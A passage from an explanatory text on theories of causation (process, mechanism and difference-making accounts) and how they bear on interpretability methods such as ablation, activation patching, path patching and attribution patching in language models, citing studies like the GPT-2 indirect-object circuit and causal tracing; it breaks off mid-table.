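Salmon originally defended such claims by saying that we can test them by experiment, but interventionists say the same about theirs, so this doesn't answer the objection. A better answer is that the mark theory requires more than dependence, since the two processes must also meet. The gardener's neglect doesn't meet anything, so it is not an interaction, even though the plant's death depends on it. The two theories treat the gardener's neglect differently, so they can't be the same theory. Froeyman's argument does show that a mark theorist needs what-if claims. Salmon evidently took this complaint seriously, because he titled the 1994 paper in which he replaced marks *Causality Without Counterfactuals*.

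Froeyman criticizes the conserved quantity theory on different grounds. When billiard balls collide, they exchange momentum, and he thinks bringing in their world-lines adds nothing. Without world-lines, Dowe's theory is much the same as David Fair's 1979 theory, in which causation is a transfer of energy or momentum. This complaint is about originality and doesn't refute the process account, because in Fair's theory something still passes from cause to effect.

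### Activities and mechanisms

A list of momentum exchanges would help little in explaining how a cell copies its DNA, and economics and psychology have nothing like a conservation law. Machamer, Darden and Craver keep the idea that causes produce their effects in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), but they stop looking for one kind of thing that always passes from cause to effect. They define a mechanism as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while diffusing and binding are activities.

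If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity. If nobody can say what that activity is, the explanation has a gap. A complete description has no such gaps, a property Machamer and colleagues call productive continuity. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who noted that "cause" is a very general word that needs more specific verbs, such as push, burn or scrape, to give it content. They allow that some interactions in physics may consist only of exchanging a conserved quantity. But biologists know much more about how one molecule binds to another than that the two have exchanged energy.

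Machamer and colleagues don't object to what-if claims, such as the claim that a cell might make a protein that binds more tightly if a single base in a stretch of DNA were different. In their view, such a claim holds because it describes activities, so it depends on production.

The philosopher Jim Bogen is more hostile. In *Analyzing Causality* (2002), he takes Woodward's theory as his example and argues that the truth of a causal claim should not depend on the truth of counterfactuals. His main reasons come from work by the logician Nuel Belnap and colleagues on predictions about systems governed partly by chance. Suppose half of the patients with some infection recover without a drug and more recover with it, and chance determines which ones. If a patient takes the drug and recovers, there may be no fact about whether he would have recovered without it, but it can still be true that the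 drug killed the bacteria. Woodward could reply that an intervention only has to change the probability of recovery. That would show that the drug helps patients in general, but not that it cured this one.

Bogen (2007), in *Causally productive activities*, uses Anscombe's idea to distinguish causes from coincidences. Bogen holds that causes involve productive activities such as pulling or burning, and denies that actual or counterfactual regularities tell us what causation is. This makes Hitchcock's objection hard to answer, because rubbing chalk onto a ball is a real and specific activity but has nothing to do with why the eight ball went in.

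Stuart Glennan's work on mechanisms combines the two approaches. His 1996 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* calls arguably the first, describes a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through parts that interact "according to direct causal laws". Machamer and colleagues objected that biology rarely has such laws. Glennan later replaced the laws with invariant generalisations about how a change in one part changes another, a condition close to Woodward's standard for explanation. The mechanism still produces the behaviour, but Glennan describes the interactions between its parts in terms of difference-making. He has since separated production, which connects events through a continuous process, from relevance, which connects an effect to the facts it depends on. In the pool example, the strike of the cue produced the eight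 ball's fall into the pocket, and the cue ball's momentum was relevant to the fall but its colour was not.

### Two relations called "cause"

Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, argues that the word "cause" itself covers two relations. One is production. The other, which he calls dependence, is difference-making between separate events. He arrives at this by considering five claims about causes, all of which he finds plausible:

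- **Transitivity:** if a causes b and b causes c, then a causes c.
- **Locality:** an unbroken chain of events in space and time connects a cause to its effect.
- **Intrinsicness:** whether a process is causal depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on what else is going on around it.
- **Dependence:** if an event would not have happened without some separate event, that other event is one of its causes.
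- **Omissions:** the failure of something to happen can be a cause or an effect.

No single relation can satisfy all five. Omissions and Locality conflict in the case of the unwatered plant. To show that Dependence and Transitivity also conflict, Hall imagines that Suzy is about to throw a rock at a window. Billy rushes to stop her but trips over a tree root, and she breaks the window. He would have stopped her if he hadn't tripped, so the breaking depends on his tripping. He wouldn't have tripped if he hadn't set out to stop her, so the tripping depends on his setting out. Dependence and Transitivity together then imply, implausibly, that Billy's attempt to stop Suzy helped cause the window to break.

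Hall's solution is that Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true of production, while Dependence and Omissions are true of difference-making. The two relations usually occur together, which would explain why philosophers had overlooked the distinction. In cases of preemption, such as the two rocks thrown at one bottle, there is production without difference-making. In cases of double prevention, there is difference-making without production. Suppose heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it on fire in June. Without the rain there would have been no forest left to burn in June, so the June fire depends on the rain, but the rain did nothing to produce it.

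Hall admits that he has shown only that the claims conflict, and that his way of dividing them is a working hypothesis. He doesn't mind if people speak of two kinds of causation instead of two concepts. He compares the word "causation" to "mother", which can mean the woman who supplied the DNA, the one who carried the child or the one who raised it.

Others have tried to restore some unity. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes that there is only one kind of causal reality, which we talk about at two levels. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, finds that none of the main approaches, including those based on interventions and processes, can provide a complete reductive analysis of causation, though some can complement one another. *Antipluralism PSA Draft* (2021) holds that production and dependence are distinct, but that only production is causation. Hall anticipated this response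 and has some sympathy for it, since production seems to him the more central notion. But he thinks it goes too far, because we use dependence to explain events and decide what to do, and he sees no other way to count omissions as causes.

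## How are ablation and patching done, and what do they measure?

Researchers can't tell which activations affect which just by recording ordinary runs, so they have to change the activations. They can do this in several ways, which can give quite different results for the same component.

### Why reading information off the activations is not enough

A probe can accurately extract a fact from a network's activations for reasons that have little to do with how the network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, gives the example of a probe meant to detect parts of speech that instead detects how common a word is, because word frequency is correlated with part of speech.

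*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised for probes that merely memorise. They gave every word a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. High selectivity suggests that the information is in the activations, but the network may still not use it. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues, who showed that probes can be very accurate for properties a model doesn't need for its task.

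Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property that a linear probe can read from its activations. They removed the directions in activation space from which the probe could read the property, then measured how the model's behaviour changed. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. They concluded that a probe's accuracy for a property does not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

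Two recent experiments show that a probe can find something the network uses, but that it takes an intervention to confirm this. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It ranked the features by how closely they matched a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the output much more often than ablating the same number that ranked highly only on the first. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) attributes probes' failures under intervention partly to how the probes are fitted. Probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to find directions that don't work under intervention, whereas probes whose penalty was chosen by testing interventions mostly find directions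 that do.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Let f(x) be a component's activation on input x. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give formulas for the three kinds of ablation:

- **Zero ablation:** f(x) ← 0
- **Mean ablation:** f(x) ← the average of f over a set of inputs
- **Resample ablation:** f(x) ← f(x̃), where x̃ is a different input

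Suppose a component's activation a is usually between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, and a later neuron computes y = ReLU(a − 3). On the current input a is 6, so y is 3. Zero ablation lowers y to 0, mean ablation lowers it to 2, and resampling from an input on which a is 4 lowers it to 1. The component's measured effect is therefore 3, 1 or 2, depending on the method. All three numbers are correct, because they measure how much y would change if a were 0, 5 or 4, respectively.

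Zero ablation gives the largest drop here because it also removes the part of the component's contribution that is the same on every input. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that later parts of a network may rely on a component's average activation as a fixed offset, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation keeps this offset and removes only what varies across the inputs used to compute the average.

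The choice of inputs for the average therefore matters. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". One name occurs twice in every such sentence, so an average over these sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. To remove this information, the researchers averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names.

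### Patching in two directions

Activation patching uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. For example, the clean prompt might be "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted one "The Louvre is in". A researcher can patch in either direction. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether this restores the answer "Rome". Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether "Rome" disappears. Noising is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second input.

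The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* suggests pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian translation to find where the model represents the language, or comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" to find where it selects which fact to recall. Patching won't detect a component that does the same thing on both prompts, however important it is. For example, if the prompts are about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as leaders of their countries, patching won't find whatever makes the model answer with a country, because both prompts call for one.

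### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. In an example of Pearl's, a drug's side effect leads patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to GPT-2 models, with the prompt in place of the drug and a neuron or attention head in place of the aspirin.

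They were studying gender bias. In their example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

The definitions are easier to compare as plain differences. Let M(x) be the component's activation on prompt x, and let Y(x, m) be the output when the prompt is x and we set the component to m. If we change the prompt from x to x′, then

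Total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

Indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

We measure the direct effect by changing the prompt while holding the component at its old value. We measure the indirect effect with a patch, which keeps the old prompt but gives the component the value it would have had on the new one.

If x is the corrupted prompt and x′ the clean one, denoising measures the indirect effect. Noising measures how much of the clean output is lost when the component has its corrupted value, Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)), which equals the total effect minus the direct effect. The two measurements are equal only if the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, which is not guaranteed in general. Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did for gender bias, which surprised them because transformers are not linear.

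### What "sufficient" and "necessary" mean

Logic gates are the simplest cases in which the directions give different results. Suppose component C receives signals from A and B, and both signals are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one signal is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are.

| Gate | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with A restored | Clean run | Clean run with A corrupted |
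|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C = A AND B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the output is A OR B, restoring A in the corrupted run restores the output, but corrupting A in the clean run changes nothing because B is still 1. If the output is A AND B, restoring A in the corrupted run changes nothing because B is still 0, but corrupting A in the clean run changes the output to 0. The total effect is 1 for both gates. For OR, A's indirect effect and the direct effect that bypasses A are both 1, so they add up to twice the total effect. For AND, both are 0.

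*How to use and interpret activation patching* describes denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. Here "sufficient" means sufficient given everything else in the corrupted run, and "necessary" means necessary given everything else in the clean run. For example, restoring the Colosseum activation may bring back "Rome", but the corrupted prompt still provides the context of an English sentence about a landmark's location. In the OR gate, A is not necessary because B can produce the same output.

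A restored activation also reflects what earlier components computed. In an imaginary circuit from the same guide, an early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron recovers the answer, because its clean activation already reflects both words. Restoring only the head doesn't, because the corrupted prompt still lacks "Peace". A researcher who used only denoising might therefore conclude that the neuron produces the answer by itself.

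### Patching one path at a time

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, so it can't show whether component A affects component C only through component B, or affects C directly while B receives A's output and amplifies it. This difference matters for an explanation, and path patching can detect it because it changes only what one component receives from another.

Wang and colleagues developed a version for attention heads. To measure how a sender head affects a receiver, they

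1. run the model on the original prompt and on a new one, and save the activations from both;
2. run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the new prompt and every other head frozen at its original value, and record what the receiver would then compute;
3. run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

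If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, this measures what Wang and colleagues call the sender's direct effect on the output. Their test resembles Woodward's test for a direct cause, which holds all other variables fixed, but they freeze only the attention heads and let the MLP layers recompute, so a "direct" path may still pass through several MLPs. Mediation analysis uses "direct effect" differently, to mean the part of the prompt's influence that bypasses the chosen component. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes path patching into a formalism for claims about where in a network a behaviour is located.

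### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used denoising to look for where a model recalls facts. They called the method causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third run, they repeat the corrupted run but restore one internal state to its value from the clean run.

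If P is the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, P\* in the corrupted run and P\*(h) in the corrupted run with state h restored, then

Total effect = P − P\*

Indirect effect of h = P\*(h) − P\*

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, the residual stream at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, which is expected because the model computes its answer from them.

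The researchers then restored the contributions of MLP and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. They also restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Doing the same with attention layers did not produce this pattern.

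This is good evidence that information about the subject affects the answer through MLPs in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues proposed more specifically that these MLPs recall stored facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Tracing alone doesn't establish that the facts are stored there, and they later tested the idea by editing the MLP weights. Whether tracing is a good guide to editing is a separate question.

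### A circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues used the sentences about Mary and John to try to identify all the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose the right name, and to say what each one does. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name ("Mary") minus the logit of the repeated one ("John"). Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

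They used path patching to find the heads that directly affected the output, then the heads that affected those, and so on back towards the prompt. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The counts below include three heads whose attention patterns are less clear-cut than those of the other heads in their class.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
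| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the repetition too, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
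| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over when someone ablates the name movers |

Patching located these heads, but the researchers needed other evidence to work out what the heads do. To check whether name movers copy names, for example, the researchers passed the vectors for names through the heads' weights. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

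They also used patching to find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the repeated name itself, or its position in the sentence. The researchers built sentences in which one or both of these were different, and patched the heads' outputs from them into the original run. The results fitted a simple formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position information is the original and −1 if it is reversed. The variable t is 1 if the name information is the original, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. With both reversed, the formula predicts −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model's output now strongly favoured "John". The formula is a generalisation in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, and it holds under six combinations of interventions with an average error of about 7%. It is more informative than the finding that ablating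 the heads hurts performance.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole against three standards. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the same average for the circuit with every other head mean-ablated.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model. The gap between the model's score, F(M), and the circuit's score, F(C), was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads had a gap of only 0.1, so a small gap doesn't show that a circuit contains everything it should.

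**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same set of heads K is removed from both, meaning that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every K. This gap was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. When the researchers searched for sets that would make the circuit fail, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

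**Minimality** requires each head in the circuit to have an effect when some suitable set of other heads is removed. All 26 heads met this requirement, though for some the effect was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit also suggested a way to make the model err. If the model picks the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one that mentioned "John" again lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

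The explanation has a large gap because the researchers left all the MLPs running. The model can still do the task when almost any one MLP is removed, but it fails when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads choose the name with help from MLPs whose role nobody had worked out.

### How far the results depend on the method

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated parts of both studies with different methods. For factual recall, they replaced the random noise by swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, using 145 pairs of prompts. Restoring groups of five neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with swapped subjects. Across group sizes, the peak was two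 to five times higher with noise.

They don't conclude that the original peak was an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave the sharper peak. But they suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. On the Mary and John task, restoring the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made one duplicate token head look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps.

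Zhang and Nanda also found that restoring a group of MLP layers together typically had a peak effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. A strong result for a group of layers may therefore reflect how the layers interact rather than the importance of any one layer.

The choice of metric also affects which components are found. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely. After one kind of name swap, the probability of the correct name averaged only 0.03, so restoring a negative name mover could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. That was too little to stand out, and one of the two negative heads went undetected. The logit difference has no lower limit, and using it revealed both. They recommend using logit difference with swapped tokens, and trying more than one choice of token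 to swap. Changing the second "John" missed most of the name movers, but almost every method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary".

### Estimating patches with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, which becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. A network's gradient gives the rate at which the output measure Y changes with each activation. If a patch would change an activation from a to a′, the estimated effect is

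estimated change in Y = (gradient of Y at a) · (a′ − a)

This takes two forward runs and one backward pass to compute the gradients, however many components there are. The estimate is exact if the output depends linearly on the activation, but it can be badly wrong if the dependence is nonlinear, as in y = ReLU(a − 3). Moving a from 1 to 6 raises y from 0 to 3, but the gradient at a = 1 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

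Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the size of such errors and where they come from. When the output changes smoothly, the largest part of the error is usually

½ δᵀHδ

where δ is a′ − a and H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient itself changes as the activations change. If y = a² and a moves from 1 to 3, for instance, y rises by 8. The gradient predicts 4, and the Hessian term supplies the other 4. Earlier fixes looked at the curvature of the component being patched, but Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between that and the curvature that matters, which arises from everything downstream.

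They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Over 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters, attribution patching was off by between 7% and 69%. Four of the combinations show how much their correction helps:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With correction | With correction in five steps |
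|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well for indirect objects in two of the models but barely helps with factual recall, and a single step makes the estimates much worse in Pythia-410M. Errors of this size can change which heads are included in a circuit. In GPT-2, exact patching ranked one duplicate token head 7th, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of more than four and ranked it 27th.

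Relevance patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes, tries to reduce the errors of attribution patching by keeping the same formula but computing the gradient with modified rules. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a small number of exact patches to learn where the estimates go wrong. It also warns that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit. In an OR gate with both inputs on, for example, corrupting either input alone has no effect, so a perfect estimate for each would be zero, even though corrupting both destroys the output.

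### Conflicting comments and code

Researchers now use patching to support causal claims about models much larger than GPT-2. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when code does one thing and its comments or names suggest another. They used four openly available models, including Llama-3.1-8B, that have 7 or 8 billion parameters each and are still small beside the leading commercial systems of 2026. The researchers wrote 45 short Python programs, each in three versions. The description and code agree in the first version. The second changes the description, for example from "even" to "odd", and the third changes the code.

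All four models often followed the misleading description when they had to predict a program's output. Abdelsalam and colleagues then patched the residual stream at every layer and token, in both directions between prompts where the description matched the code and prompts where the two conflicted. The patches that shifted the answer were at the changed words or code in early layers, at a few tokens in between in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. The paper describes the states at these positions as causally driving the shift.

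Much of this pattern would appear in any transformer. Restoring the changed tokens before the first layer is equivalent to restoring the original prompt, so it must restore the answer. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token only from the final position, so patching that position must also restore the answer. The informative result is that so few tokens carry the difference in the layers between. A patch to the residual stream replaces everything that earlier layers have written at that position. It can therefore show where the relevant information is at a given depth, but not which heads or MLPs put it there or how the model weighs the description against the code. The researchers suggest using these results to narrow the search for later work with path patching.

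## When does changing an activation count as a proper intervention?

Code that overwrites an activation easily meets most of Woodward's four conditions for an intervention. But the conditions concern a particular variable X, and it matters whether X is a list of numbers inside the network or something the researcher hopes those numbers represent.

### Woodward's conditions in software

The manipulation has to change X. Overwriting an activation does this unless the new value happens to equal the old one.

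The manipulation also has to free X from its usual causes. Setting a neuron to zero does this, because the neuron is then zero whatever the prompt. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which treats a network as a structural causal model, calls this a hard intervention and contrasts it with soft interventions, which replace a group of neurons' computation with a simpler formula. Under a soft intervention, X may still depend on the input. Steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to an activation, is soft in this sense. If an activation is 2 on one prompt and 5 on another, adding 3 gives 5 and 8, so the activation still depends on the prompt. A steering experiment may still be informative, but it isn't an intervention by Woodward's definition.

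He also requires that the manipulation be independent of other causes of the outcome. Researchers choose the source prompt for a patch to match the prompt they patch into, which seems to break this rule. The matching doesn't distort the measured effect, because they can run the same prompt with and without the patch and keep everything else identical. A drug trial can't compare the same patient with and without treatment under identical conditions, so it has to rely on random assignment.

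The last requirement is that the manipulation affect the outcome only through X. The code meets this requirement if X is the activation itself. But if X is the country named in the prompt, the patch may be fat-handed, because it also replaces any other information the head carries, such as the prompt's language.

These conditions don't require the new value to be one that X would ever take on its own. Woodward deliberately omits that requirement because he wants to allow interventions on the moon's gravity. But someone who wants to know how a network normally works has reason to worry about off-distribution activations, internal states that no ordinary input would produce.

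### States that no input produces

Such states arise easily, as with the pair of neurons from Geiger and colleagues. Inputs of 1 and 0 give activations (1, 0), and inputs of 0 and 1 give (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1). Each neuron has the value 1 in one of the original runs, but no input gives both neurons that value at once.

*Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) warned that editing activations directly breaks the correlations between them, and that the resulting output could be misleading. It proposed compressing the activations with a second network, editing the compressed version and expanding it again, in the hope that the second network would restore the correlations.

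Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that the problem is nearly unavoidable when researchers swap the values of individual neurons. Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. If the network's natural activations fill a solid shape without dents or holes, swapping coordinates between them is guaranteed to give a point inside the shape only when the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In a ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box, some swaps give points outside.

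They also measured the shift for three common methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- adding the average difference between two classes of activation;
- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them;
- swapping directions found by distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to swap so that the outputs match those of a proposed algorithm.

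Grant and colleagues' main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. For each of the three methods, they compared edited activations with natural ones, using the distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline. The edited activations were further from the natural ones than this baseline in all three cases. They add that this doesn't make the methods invalid, because only some shifts matter.

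### Harmless and pernicious shifts

A shift is harmless if the rest of the network ignores it. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

The null space of a matrix W is the set of vectors that W maps to zero. Adding one of these vectors to an activation may produce an activation that no input would, but multiplying by W still gives the same result. A shift outside the null space can also be harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a number in the activation is positive, changing it from 2 to 7 makes no difference, even if no input would produce a 7 alongside the activation's other values.

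Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious if it activates a pathway that is silent in normal operation, or if it changes behaviour only in contexts that the researcher didn't test. Their example of the silent pathway has a layer of four numbers, a to d, followed by three neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

n₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)

n₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers A if the three neurons add up to more than zero and B otherwise. A and B each have two natural states. A researcher takes the average difference between the A states and the B states, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to each B state.

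| State | (a, b, c, d) | (n₁, n₂, n₃) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| B edited, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | A |
| B edited, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |

The edit turns both B answers into A. In case 1, however, it works entirely through n₃, which no natural state activates, so the result doesn't show how the network normally recognises A.

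Grant and colleagues note that moving the edited states to the nearest point between the natural A states stops the edit from changing the answer, and they take this to confirm that the unnatural shift caused the effect. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two A states, and the network gives that average a score of 0 and so answers B. The average of two natural states needn't be a natural state, which is also a reason to be cautious about mean ablation.

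To show how an edit can have a delayed effect, they add a third answer, C, and a context value that favours it. The edited case 1 still gives A at low context values, but at 0.9 it gives C, which no natural state would give at that value. Someone who tested only low values would therefore think the edit was safe.

### Keeping edits close to natural states

Distributed alignment search normally judges a direction only by the outputs it produces. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for landing far from natural activations. Let ĥ be the patched activation, and let h\* be an average of natural activations on inputs where the variables have the values that the patch was supposed to give them. The penalty is

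½‖ĥ − h\*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h\*)

The first term of the penalty grows with the distance between the two vectors, and the second lowers the penalty as their directions become more similar. A weight sets how much the penalty matters relative to getting the right output.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on the penalty reduced the Earth Mover's Distance without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training used a version of the penalty alone, applied only to the directions being swapped. The distance along the two informative dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes not used in training. Across 30 training runs, smaller distances were associated with better transfer, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer. However, the runs used three different training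 objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of this association.

The penalty reduces harmless and harmful shifts alike, and a small shift can still activate a neuron that was inactive. Grant and colleagues concede both points and also concede that they have no general method for telling which shifts are harmful.

This matters for the checks researchers now run on their own experiments. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. It sensibly compares this with the similarity between pairs of unedited activations, which ranged from 0.997 to 1.000 for the middle 90% of pairs. So activations at those positions point in almost the same direction even without editing, and a high cosine is easy to get. *Mechanism-Level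 Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats a cosine of at least 0.9984, together with a small divergence between probability distributions, as confirmation that its mixtures of two activations remain natural. These numbers show that the edits were small, but not that they followed routes the network normally uses.

### Patching along a direction

The most disputed example involves patching one direction in activation space and leaving the rest unchanged. Suppose a component's activation is a pair of numbers (u, w). The number u is 1 when some feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but it has no effect on the output. Changing w would change the output, but w is 0 on every input.

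Patching the whole activation from a source run, (1, 0), into a base run, (−1, 0), replaces u and leaves w at 0, so the output doesn't change. Now suppose a researcher patches only along the direction (1, 1). The rule is

patched = base + (p_source − p_base)v

where v is the direction scaled to length 1 and each p is how far an activation extends along it. Here v is (1/√2, 1/√2), p_source is 1/√2 and p_base is −1/√2. The difference is √2, and multiplying it by v gives (1, 1). The patched activation is

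(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Now w is 1, and the output changes as if the feature had appeared. The variation comes from u and the influence on the output comes from w, although u and w are unrelated in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

Makelov and colleagues found it in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. The S-inhibition heads signal the repeated name's position, and Wang and colleagues had found no important role for the MLP that follows them in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction carrying this signal, first inside that MLP and then in the residual stream after it. The MLP's inner activation has 3,072 numbers, which a matrix turns into 768, so the matrix's null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. They could remove the part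 of the direction in this null space, which has no effect on the MLP's output, and test whether the patch still worked. The residual stream has no such exact null space, so there they removed the part that doesn't affect where the name mover heads attend.

| Patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
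| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
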